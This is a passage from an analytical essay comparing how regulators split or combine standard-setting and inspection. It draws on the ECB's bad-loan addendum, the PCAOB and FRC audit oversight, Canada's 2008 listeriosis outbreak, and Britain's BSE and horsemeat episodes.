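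In 2017 the large euro-area banks held roughly €800 billion of non-performing loans, loans that borrowers have stopped repaying or probably won't repay in full. Banks set money aside to cover the expected losses, and supervisors suspected that many were setting aside too little and doing it too late. The ECB issued general guidance in March. On October 4 it published a draft addendum saying that a bank should fully cover a newly bad loan within two years if the loan had no collateral, and within seven if it did.

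Suppose a bank has an unsecured bad loan of €100 million. It expects to recover €40 million, so under accounting rules it sets aside €60 million. Under the draft, the ECB would expect the bank to cover all €100 million after two years. If the accounting rules didn't allow the bank to set aside more, the ECB would expect it to subtract the other €40 million from its capital. No EU law required that. A bank that departed from the timetable would have to explain why, and if the explanation didn't satisfy the ECB, the ECB could use its legal powers against the bank.

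Antonio Tajani, the president of the European Parliament, wrote to the ECB on October 9 to ask whether it could issue the addendum without the legislature. FIRSTonline's *EU on Npl* reports that in November the Parliament's lawyers said it could not, because the addendum contained binding general rules for every bank the ECB supervised. The Council's lawyers reached much the same conclusion on November 23.

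The Council of the European Union's *Contribution of the Legal Service* (2017) argues that the ECB can order a bank to set aside more money only after establishing that this particular bank is breaking the law, is likely to within a year, or has failed to manage its risks soundly. The ECB can't impose the same requirement on all banks at once, which is a job for the legislators, with the Commission and the EBA. EU courts judge whether a document has legal effects by its wording, context, substance and purpose, even if it is called "guidance". In 2015 a court decided that an ECB policy paper on where clearing houses should be located had such effects. By the same test, the Legal Service thought, a timetable that banks must follow or explain, backed by the supervisor's powers, was regulation.

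The ECB's chief supervisor, Danièle Nouy, insisted in testimony that the addendum fell "within the supervisory mandate and powers of the ECB", BeBeez reports. The Commission backed the ECB. Its vice-president, Valdis Dombrovskis, said he was confident that the final text would stay within the ECB's powers, according to Gulf Times' *ECB defends plan to tackle bad debt*.

Nouy's position is stronger than the legal opinions suggest. The ECB supervised well over a hundred banks, and to be fair it had to treat similar banks alike, so its staff needed a common benchmark for how much cover is enough. Leaving that benchmark unpublished and applying it through private letters would look more like case-by-case supervision, but it would be much worse for the banks, because they couldn't plan for it or contest it. The Council's lawyers were probably right that the draft worked as a rule, but any supervisor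 that treats a hundred banks consistently will end up with something like a rule.

The ECB's *Feedback statement* counts 35 responses to the consultation, with almost 500 comments. Eleven responses came from Italy, where banks held many bad loans, and no other country sent more than three. The final addendum appeared on March 15, 2018. It kept the two-year and seven-year limits but moved the start to loans that went bad from April 2018, according to Agence Europe's *ECB's revised addendum setting prudential expectations for new non-performing loans published* (2018). Shearman & Sterling's *European Central Bank Confirms Its Approach to Supervising Non-Performing Loans Levels* (2018) reports that the ECB described the timetable as non-binding and as the starting point for a conversation with each bank. This moved the ECB closer to judging banks individually, as the lawyers said the law required.

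The legislators then wrote their own rule on minimum cover for bad loans, which the Commission had proposed on March 14, 2018, the day before the ECB's final text. The law took effect in April 2019 and applied only to new lending. It gave banks three years to cover an unsecured loan, one more than the ECB had wanted. That August the ECB aligned its own timetable with the law and limited it mainly to older loans.

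The ECB had no power to make the formal rule, but it created a de facto one. This also worked as a way of getting the law changed, since banks had a binding rule about eighteen months after the ECB's first draft. The comparison with London is awkward for supporters of combined bodies. The FSA could have rewritten its liquidity rule at any time but for years didn't try, while the ECB, which had no such power, got most of what it wanted, though by a route that two sets of lawyers considered unlawful. The desire of the people in charge for a stricter rule seems to have mattered more than their authority to write one.

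### The auditors and the stress tests

In 2016 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, reported on the ECB's first years as a supervisor under this divided system. The teams that supervise each large bank combine ECB staff with people from national authorities, and the auditors found that the ECB depended heavily on national staff, whose numbers and skills it did not control. National supervisors also led most on-site inspections, so responsibility for inspection was itself divided. The auditors complained that the ECB had withheld documents they needed to judge its efficiency.

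Its 2019 report on stress tests bears more directly on the division between writing rules and inspecting. In a stress test, banks calculate what would happen to their capital in an imaginary recession. For the 2018 EU-wide test, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, designed the recession. The EBA wrote the method and published the results, and the ECB and national supervisors checked the banks' calculations.

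The auditors found that the recession in the test was milder than the one after 2008, and that the EBA had chosen banks by size rather than risk. The EBA had few staff for the work and relied on supervisors to ensure the results were reliable. Its decisions also needed the support of a board of the heads of national supervisory authorities, whose countries' banks were being tested. A harsh scenario or a poor result would reflect badly on the people who had been supervising those banks.

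The problem had already appeared in 2011, when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the EBA's test in July and needed a rescue by October. The auditors recommended that the EBA take more control over which banks are tested and how severe a recession the test assumes, and that the Commission review the EBA's staff and governance. Taking more control would mean that the EBA, whose main work is drafting standards, checks more of the banks' figures itself.

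## Company auditors in the United States

Bank supervisors and investors both start from accounts that a private auditor has already checked. Every American company that sells shares to the public has to hire an accounting firm to audit its accounts, so the auditor's customer is the company it inspects. Until 2002 the accounting profession wrote the rules for audits and also checked whether its members followed them. Congress then moved both jobs to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which took them away from the profession but kept them together.

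### Peer review before Enron

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, wrote the auditing standards. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, could have set its own but mostly left the job to the accountants. Firms that audited listed companies also reviewed one another. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes how the profession paid for these reviews, which even the largest firms had only once every three years. Critics thought the reviewers lacked independence and that enforcement was weak. A separate board oversaw the reviews, but the profession funded that too, and in 2000 the profession refused to pay for some special reviews that the SEC wanted.

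Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed within a year. A month after the bankruptcy, the accounting firm Deloitte published its peer review of Andersen and found its quality controls adequate. The review did not cover the Enron audit, because peer reviewers normally left out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit.

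### One board under the SEC

After a second huge fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, the House passed the reform by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) gives the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) the power to set audit standards and to inspect, investigate and punish accounting firms. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation funded mainly by fees from listed companies. Only two of its five board members may be accountants, and none may take money from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension.

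The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let the SEC dismiss a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now dismiss members at will.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the PCAOB to adopt standards proposed by professional groups it recognises, as long as it keeps the power to change them. The AICPA could therefore have kept drafting standards while the PCAOB inspected auditors, but in April 2003 the PCAOB chose to write the standards itself. It gave standards, inspections and enforcement to separate groups of staff, all overseen by the same five board members.

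### What inspectors read and what they publish

U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires a yearly inspection of any firm that regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and an inspection at least every three years for the rest. Only six firms are large enough for yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. Congress explicitly allowed them to choose audits in litigation, because excluding such audits had kept Enron out of Andersen's review. Inspectors also examine the firm's quality control, including how it trains staff, supervises audits and decides which clients to accept. An inspection does not cover all of a firm's audits and is not meant to find every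 fault in those it does cover, according to PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*.

The report has two parts. The first describes audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. Such a finding doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The second part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, which by law stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months to the PCAOB's satisfaction. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but it also means that outsiders rarely see the findings that would help them most in judging whether the rules on quality control work. The PCAOB's rule-writers can see all of these findings, which ought to be a large advantage of having standard-setting and inspection in one institution.

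Some foreign governments refused to let American inspectors in. A 2020 law requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for two years in a row (originally three). China gave access in 2022 after refusing for over a decade.

### What the studies measure

More than 600 accounting firms with fewer than 100 listed clients each stopped auditing listed companies after 2002, according to *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011). The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and they had worse reports from peer reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company might not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had improved auditing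 by driving out weak firms.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, studied the same departures using different measures: how much of a client's reported profit rested on managers' discretionary estimates, and how likely the client was to correct its accounts later. They did not find that the departing firms were worse than the small firms that took over their clients. The choice of measure matters because Aobdia, who had access to the PCAOB's inspection data, found that going-concern opinions were associated with more audit deficiencies, so a rise in such warnings may not mean better audits.

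Because some foreign governments refused PCAOB inspections, Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality*, could compare auditors the PCAOB was able to inspect with auditors it wasn't. All of them had clients listed in the United States, and the two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. This was true in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Governments that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, but the similarity of the two groups before inspections makes this less worrying. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found improvements even in audits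 of foreign companies with no American listing, which the PCAOB doesn't oversee, so the auditors seem to have changed their general habits.

Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted companies' accounts more once auditors were inspected. If they did, share prices should move further when profits differ from what analysts expected. The study compared 4,289 companies whose American auditors came under inspection in 2003 and 2004 with 579 foreign companies that were listed in the United States but had auditors not yet open to inspection. An earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price by 3.7% before the new system and by about 4.4% afterwards.

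A lot else changed in those years. The Act also required managers to certify their accounts and auditors to test companies' financial controls. But the effect was stronger among companies exempt from those tests, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients. A second comparison gave a similar result using only American companies with small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB had spread over three years. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

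None of these studies measures the effect of combining inspection and standard-setting in one institution. They compare independent inspection with peer review or with no inspection, and Gipper and colleagues write that they can't separate the effects of standards, inspections and penalties. The timing does offer a clue, because in 2003 and 2004 the PCAOB's inspectors checked audits mostly against standards that the AICPA had written. The early gains therefore came from a new inspector applying another body's rules, roughly as in a split system.

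### The interim standards

On April 16, 2003, the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence on what the SEC called an "initial, transitional basis". It needed rules in force before it could inspect anyone, and writing a full set would have taken years.

| Subject of the interim standard | PCAOB adopted a replacement | Years since April 2003 |
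|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk of errors in the accounts | 2010 | 7 |
| Confirming figures with banks and customers | September 2023 | 20 |
| The auditor's general responsibilities | May 2024 | 21 |
| Firms' quality control | May 2024, to start in December 2026 | 21 (nearly 24 to the start date) |

Some interim standards have not yet been replaced. According to the PCAOB's *Interim Standards*, they remain in effect "substantially in the form adopted", and staff are working out which to amend, replace or drop.

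The quality control standard is the best test of whether inspectors improve the rules. In their first limited inspections, whose reports came out in 2004, PCAOB inspectors criticised the quality controls of all four of the largest firms. They kept finding such problems for two decades, while the PCAOB's rule-writers, who could read every unpublished criticism, left the old standard in place. CFO Dive reports that the PCAOB finally adopted a new standard by a vote of four to one. The dissenter, Christina Ho, agreed that the old standard was outdated but objected to rushing its replacement.

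The standard on confirmation sets out how auditors should check a company's figures with outsiders, for example by asking a bank whether the company has the cash it reports. The AICPA wrote it in the early 1990s, when auditors sent letters by post. The PCAOB proposed a replacement in 2010, never finished it, and started again in 2022. The PCAOB (2023) described the old standard as outdated when it adopted the new one.

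An inspector's finding usually means a firm broke a rule, not that the rule is bad, and the PCAOB thinks the ideas in many interim standards are still sound. Some of the delay in replacing them may therefore have done little harm. But standard-setters that don't conduct inspections moved faster. The AICPA, which still writes standards for audits of private companies, had rewritten its confirmation standard by about 2012. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards most other countries use, completed new quality rules in 2020, four years before the PCAOB.

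Likely causes of the PCAOB's slowness are that the SEC must approve each change, that firms and companies resist expensive ones, and that the SEC has repeatedly replaced the PCAOB's leaders, each of whom brought a new agenda. Pride of authorship can't explain it, because the PCAOB hadn't written these standards and could have blamed the profession for their faults.

The PCAOB can move quickly when the pressure is strong enough. Companies complained loudly about the cost of its 2004 standard on testing their financial controls. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors applying the standard were doing a good deal of unnecessary work, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with a simpler one. In this case inspection helped correct a rule, and the change was one that the companies paying for the audits wanted.

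### The KPMG inspection lists

Inspections work partly because a firm doesn't know far in advance which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing poorly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspection official, who brought confidential papers, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. In 2016 and early 2017, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG passed on newer lists through another former colleague who had moved there. KPMG staff reviewed some of the chosen audits again while the files were still open, so that inspectors would find fewer problems.

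The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it after learning that one of her own audits was on the list. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another over cheating in staff training exams. The SEC had meanwhile appointed a new chairman and four new members to the PCAOB.

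Putting the rule-writers in a different institution would not have prevented the leak to KPMG. It came from inspectors who wanted to work for the firms they inspected, and a separate inspectorate would recruit from the same small pool. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the PCAOB bar former staff from practising before it for up to a year, but that doesn't stop them from joining a firm the day after they leave. The leak also made the inspection results less reliable as evidence, since KPMG's results for those years partly reflect audits it had prepared for the inspectors.

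### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. A House committee approved the plan on April 30, and the full House passed it on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a large budget bill, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the plan broke the Byrd Rule. The plan would have needed 60 votes to stay in the bill, and the Senate dropped it.

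The plan would have kept standards and inspection together and moved both from the PCAOB into the SEC, which supervises them. When the SEC approved rules or heard appeals against inspection findings, one of its departments would have been reviewing another. Funding was a more immediate worry. Flook (2025) reports in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending.

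A group of academics and former board members, including DeFond, Lamoreaux and Leuz, opposed the plan in CFA Institute's *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025). They warned that experienced inspectors would not accept government pay and that the PCAOB's inspection agreements, which covered 58 foreign jurisdictions including China, might be impossible to renegotiate. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 221 audits by 78 foreign firms. The group also argued that the SEC already controlled the PCAOB's members, rules and budget and could make any savings it wanted. Events over the next few months confirmed the SEC's control.

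### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members and kept one existing member, according to Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026). It also cut the members' pay sharply, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms. He was eligible because the Act requires an accountant who chairs the PCAOB to have been out of practice for at least five years.

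The SEC's chief accountant, also a former Ernst & Young partner, wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality systems instead of individual audits, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland in much this way before 2008. Logothetis, by contrast, proposes using firms' internal assessments to find the riskiest audits, and says inspectors might then examine more individual audits than before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

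Either plan would make inspectors depend more on what firms report about themselves, so the new quality control standard matters more. Logothetis said in April that he would modify the standard but keep its start date of December 15, 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). In June the PCAOB proposed removing several of the standard's requirements, including one that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality systems (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Dropping that outside check while relying more on the firms' own assessments would be a mistake.

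The rest of the year's record is mixed. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represented investors. In October, the PCAOB revised its agenda for new standards after inviting public comments on it for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). In November, it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*), which doesn't look like a retreat from enforcement.

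Inspection reports published in August showed better results at the six largest firms (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). A month later, Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog asked whether the SEC or the new board was diluting the findings for the most influential firms. Inspectors probably did most of that work in 2025, before the new members arrived, so the findings may not have been diluted. But outsiders can't easily check, because the PCAOB writes the standards, chooses which audits to inspect and decides what counts as a deficiency.

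### Britain's Financial Reporting Council

Britain reached a similar arrangement by expanding the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a small body that oversaw accounting standards. In the early 2000s, after Enron, the government made the FRC responsible for setting audit standards, inspecting the largest audits and disciplining accountants. It had weaker legal powers than the PCAOB and relied partly on voluntary funding from industry.

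Carillion, a large construction company, collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. The British government asked John Kingman, a former Treasury official who chaired the insurer Legal & General, to review the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). His report that December called the FRC a "ramshackle house" and criticised it as too close to the firms and too slow to act. Kingman recommended replacing it with a new regulator that had stronger statutory powers and answered to Parliament. The new regulator would still have both set audit standards and inspected audits.

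Successive governments accepted most of this but failed to legislate. Ministers published detailed plans in 2021, and a new government promised a draft bill in 2024 but shelved it in January 2026. Even without a new law, the FRC got new leaders and more inspectors. By its own grading, the share of inspected audits at the largest firms that needed no more than limited improvements rose from about two thirds in 2019–20 to 77% in 2022–23.

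The FRC also provides the best example of a combined audit regulator correcting a rule. In September 2019, citing its enforcement cases and recent company failures, it tightened the standard on when auditors must warn that a company may not survive. The international board whose standard the FRC had adapted finished its own revision about five years later. But the FRC had been inspecting audits under the old rule for well over a decade, and it changed the rule only after Carillion collapsed.

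## Food in Canada and the United Kingdom

The audit regulators in Washington and London write the standards that their own inspectors apply, but Canada divides this work for food. Health Canada, the federal health department, decides how much of a dangerous bacterium a food may contain, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) inspects the factories. Britain put most of its food rules under one agency in 2000. In 2010 it moved some of those rules elsewhere but left their enforcement with the agency. Both countries later had meat scandals, and official reviews examined how much the division of work was to blame.

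### Canada's two bodies

Until 1997, Canada's federal departments for health, agriculture and fisheries each inspected food. The government then merged their inspection programmes into the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA). The new agency reported to the minister of agriculture, whose department also supports farmers and food companies. Health Canada continued to set the standards and had to assess how well the CFIA did its food safety work. The Public Health Agency of Canada has tracked illness in people since 2004.

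Health Canada set the limits for bacteria in food, but the CFIA wrote the manual on how meat factories should stay within them. The manual had roughly the force of a regulation, so the CFIA wrote some of the rules it enforced. The Independent Listeriosis Investigative Review (2009), an official investigation led by the health administrator Sheila Weatherill, found gaps and overlaps between the two bodies' policies.

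### The 2008 listeriosis outbreak

*Listeria monocytogenes* is a bacterium that keeps growing in a refrigerator. Healthy people rarely fall ill from it, but it can kill the old and the frail. In 2008, sliced meat from a Maple Leaf Foods factory on Bartor Road in Toronto made 57 people ill, and 22 of them died. Almost 80% of those who fell ill had been in a care home or hospital that served meat from large packs made for institutions.

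For about a year, starting in the summer of 2007, the company's own tests had found Listeria on the same production lines every two or three weeks. Each time, staff disinfected the lines, tested again, got a clean result and considered the problem solved. Company policy required someone to look for patterns in the results, but nobody did. Experts hired by the company later concluded that the bacteria had probably been growing in meat residue deep inside the slicing machines. News of the repeated findings reached head office but not the chief executive.

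The CFIA's inspectors didn't know about the Listeria on factory equipment. A House of Commons of Canada committee explained that factories had to report Listeria in finished products but not on equipment, and the inspectors' instructions did not tell them to ask. The inspectors would therefore have had nothing to pass on to the rule-writers even if both had worked in the same body.

### Which rules were missing

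| What was missing | Who could change it | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on factories to test equipment and surfaces for Listeria | CFIA, through its manual | Early 2009 |
| A duty to report positive results to inspectors at once | CFIA, through its manual | Early 2009 |
| Approval of two additives that slow the growth of Listeria | Health Canada | Autumn 2008, provisionally |
| A clearer national policy on Listeria in ready-to-eat food | Health Canada | April 2011 |

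The first two gaps mattered most, and the CFIA could have closed both without Health Canada. After the outbreak, it closed them in about six months. In 2005, the CFIA had stopped requiring its inspectors to check factory surfaces for Listeria. According to the Listeriosis Investigative Review, it did this at least partly to keep Canadian requirements in line with American ones and so protect exports. Some witnesses told the parliamentary committee that the old checks had probably not been very effective. One of them was Michael McCain, the president of Maple Leaf Foods, who had an interest in saying so.

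The gaps in Health Canada's work are better evidence against separating standard-setting from inspection. The department's 2004 policy recommended surface testing and advised factories to clean and test again after a positive result, as Maple Leaf did. The policy also mentioned "trend analysis" without explaining what it meant or should achieve. American factories had used the two additives for almost a decade while Canadian applications waited in a queue that Health Canada handled in order of arrival. Managers in charge of both approvals and inspection might have moved the additives up the queue, but only if they had known that Listeria was a pressing problem. Even if the additives had been approved sooner, Maple Leaf would not have had to use them.

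Weatherill wanted a new Listeria policy by March 2010. *Canada Rolls Out New Listeria Policy for RTE Food* (Flynn, 2010) reported that the policy would take effect in April 2011, more than two years after the CFIA tightened its own rules. Supporters of combined bodies would expect this kind of delay from a separate rule-writer. But Health Canada provisionally approved the additives within a few months of the outbreak, so it could move quickly when it considered something urgent.

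### Too few visits

In April 2008, while Listeria was spreading through the Bartor Road plant, the CFIA introduced a new inspection system in all federally registered meat plants. The system did not clearly require inspectors to check a plant's Listeria controls. The day inspector for Bartor Road covered seven sites, and cleaning crews worked in the middle of the night, when no inspector was due to visit.

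Under the old system, the CFIA was supposed to audit the plant every three months. It did three audits instead of twelve between 2005 and 2007, and none in 2008. The new system required a full audit only once every two years. Yet the CFIA's own programme for fish plants required one every six months, because research had shown that standards tend to slip when full inspections are eight months or more apart. The same agency ran both programmes, but it did not apply this lesson to meat.

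Weatherill could not determine whether the CFIA had enough inspectors, because she lacked detailed information and heard conflicting accounts. She recommended that outside experts find out. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Canadian inspectors failed to adopt more rigorous U.S. measures* relays a newspaper report that the factory's single inspector mostly checked company paperwork, although officials had given the impression that inspectors were there full time. A single body that both wrote the rules and inspected the plant would probably have missed the contamination too if its inspectors had the same workload and instructions.

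### The emergency and the agriculture minister

Toronto's public health department started investigating in mid-July 2008. By July 29, Ontario health units had reported 24 cases, when they would normally expect 11. The CFIA opened its own investigation on August 7, and Maple Leaf recalled the first products on August 17. Federal and provincial governments had agreed on a protocol for such outbreaks in 2004, but few officials above director level knew about it. Public health officials assumed that food inspectors would lead once a food was suspected.

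This confusion came from separating the tracking of illness from the tracing of food, not from separating rule-writing from inspection. The confusion probably caused few deaths, because listeriosis can take up to 70 days to appear and most of the people who fell ill had eaten the meat before anyone detected the outbreak.

The agriculture minister led nearly all the daily news conferences, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. Weatherill thought the minister had a legitimate role but that the arrangement seemed to limit what the government could tell people about their health. Her findings don't show that the agriculture ministry pressed inspectors to be lenient with Maple Leaf. The concern for exports in 2005 comes closest to evidence of such a bias, but a health minister might have had the same concern, since meat processing was one of Canada's largest manufacturing industries.

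Weatherill considered having one organisation do everything but decided this would be too complex and inefficient a way to close the gaps. She recommended a committee of the three bodies' most senior officials under an independent chair. The government accepted her 57 recommendations and published a progress report in December 2011, but the CFIA and the Public Health Agency wrote the report themselves, according to Food Safety News (2011).

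### The move to the health minister

In October 2013 the Canadian government moved the CFIA's food safety work from the agriculture minister to the health minister. It wanted to improve how it regulated, shared information and communicated with the public, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Food Inspection Agency Joins Health Portfolio* (2013). The Canada Gazette's *Transfer of Duties Order* (2013) left the agriculture minister with farming duties unrelated to food safety.

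Rules and inspection stayed in separate bodies, but a disagreement between them could now go to a single minister. Before, two ministers would have had to agree or the prime minister would have had to step in. The single minister provides the referee that Tirole thought rival agencies need.

Michael Ferguson, Canada's Auditor General, reported on food recalls the following month, but he was judging events before the move. In 2012 the CFIA handled the largest meat recall in Canadian history, after E. coli contaminated beef from an XL Foods plant in Alberta. Ferguson concluded that the CFIA investigated promptly and made sure recalled products left the shops, but "did not adequately manage the food recall system" (quoted in The Western Producer's *Auditor finds CFIA response inadequate* (2013)). Global News' *Follow up after recalls a problem for food inspection agency auditor finds* describes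 widespread confusion among CFIA officials in emergencies and multiple calls to XL Foods during the recall. These officials all worked for one agency, so dividing the work between institutions can't explain the confusion.

Staff shortages can't explain much of the XL Foods case either. The CFIA had 46 people at the plant, and an independent review in 2013 still found a weak food safety culture among both the company's managers and CFIA staff.

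Health Canada's duty to assess the CFIA let the standard-setter criticise the inspector and recommend changes, but not require them. One of these assessments, the Government of Canada's *The Food Emergency Response System of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency*, recommended better coordination between headquarters and the regions and a clear policy on when to use recall powers.

The CFIA has also had serious failures since the move. In 2024, Listeria in plant-based milk from a factory near Toronto killed three people. The CFIA's method of ranking factories by risk had ranked that factory low.

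### Mad cow disease and Britain's agriculture ministry

In November 1986, British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to both support farming and protect consumers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote and regulate nuclear power.

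A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and had worried that the public would overreact. It judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake, but did not find that the ministry had sacrificed consumers to farmers or that the government had lied. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted information about the disease, partly out of concern for exports. It did not ask the government's chief medical officer for advice until March 1988.

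The ministry acted before it had proof of a danger to people. It banned the suspect feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from human food. The double duty seems to have affected what the ministry told people more than the rules it wrote.

The secrecy also weakened inspection. Until 1995, local councils inspected slaughterhouses. Because the official message was that beef was safe, nobody told their inspectors that lives might depend on the 1989 ban. When the ministry's vets made unannounced visits in 1995, they found widespread failures, including pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. A ministry could also withhold the reason for a rule from its own inspectors, but this would be harder if the people who knew the reason worked in the same building.

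In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

### The Food Standards Agency

While still in opposition, Tony Blair asked Philip James, a nutrition scientist, to design a new food regulator. Parliament passed the law in 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry reported. The agency is a government department without a minister of its own and answers to Parliament through health ministers. Its board meets in public. The agriculture ministry lost its food safety work and was dissolved in 2001, when the new Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) took over farming.

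The reform separated food safety from the promotion of farming but kept rule-making and some inspection together, because the Food Standards Agency also took charge of the Meat Hygiene Service, which had inspected slaughterhouses since 1995. Councils continued to inspect shops, restaurants and most factories under a code the agency wrote.

| Task in England | 1995 to 2000 | 2000 to 2010 | Since 2010 |
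|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety rules | Agriculture and health ministries | Food Standards Agency | Food Standards Agency |
| Composition and general labelling rules | Agriculture ministry | Food Standards Agency | Defra |
| Nutrition policy | Mainly health ministry | Food Standards Agency and health ministry | Health ministry |
| Inspecting slaughterhouses | Meat Hygiene Service, under the agriculture ministry | Meat Hygiene Service, under the Food Standards Agency | Food Standards Agency |
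| Inspecting most other food businesses | Councils | Councils | Councils |

In April 2010 the Food Standards Agency absorbed the Meat Hygiene Service. The merger changed little about who wrote the rules and who inspected, because the service already answered to the agency. Questions about cost continued. The National Audit Office's efficiency review, *Food Standards Agency the delivery of meat hygiene official controls*, made 29 recommendations on matters such as staffing, structure and inspection fees, and the agency accepted them.

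The new coalition government made a bigger change later that year. It gave Defra, the department responsible for farming, the rules on what food must contain and on labelling unrelated to safety, and moved nutrition policy to the Department of Health. Enforcement stayed where it was. For the first time since 2000, the people who wrote the rules on what could be sold as beef worked in a different institution from those who organised the checks. Scotland and Northern Ireland left all these rules with the Food Standards Agency.

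### Horsemeat

In late 2012 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland noticed that the price of beef had risen sharply but the price of beef products in shops had not gone up. Horsemeat had also become cheaper. The authority suspected fraud, tested some products and found horse DNA in beef products sold at Tesco, Iceland and Lidl. It told the British on January 14, 2013, and published the results the next day.

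The Food Standards Agency met the industry on the day of publication and agreed a plan. By the end of August, food companies had tested 24,480 samples and found horse DNA in 47. Councils tested 514 beef products and found it in two. Some people worried that the meat might also contain phenylbutazone, a horse medicine banned from human food. The apparent labelling fraud might therefore also have been a safety problem, and after 2010 different departments were responsible for labelling and safety.

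The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013) found that the 2010 division had confused people and brought no obvious benefit to those doing the checks. Senior officials understood that the Food Standards Agency was in charge of the response, but some of its staff and some councils did not know this or did not see why. Councils also complained that they had to deal with departments that worked in different ways.

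The division also weakened the flow of information. Defra had a group of experts who identified risks of food fraud and developed tests. Irish officials dealt mainly with the Food Standards Agency, and told the auditors that it would help them to know the results of the Defra group's work. Defra, in turn, relied on test results held by the Food Standards Agency. In 2012, one in six products tested for the meat of another species failed, but none of these tests covered horse. A single team that saw those results and chose the next year's tests might have thought to test for it.

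But British authorities had not tested for horsemeat since 2003, seven years before the division. For most of that time, the Food Standards Agency was responsible for both the rules and the test results. It still was in Scotland and Northern Ireland in 2012, and nobody there tested for horse either. The Irish regulator, which was also responsible for both safety and authenticity, caught the fraud because its staff paid attention to prices. The 2010 division therefore explains the confused early response much better than it explains the failure to catch the fraud.

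### Budgets and private tests

Spending cuts coincided with the division. Official laboratories in England tested about a quarter fewer food samples after 2009–10, partly because councils had less money and partly because they chose samples more carefully. The number of public analysts, the scientists who test food for councils, fell from 40 to 29. Since 2008–09, 63% of councils had reduced their food law staff, although the Food Standards Agency's research had so far found no effect on results.

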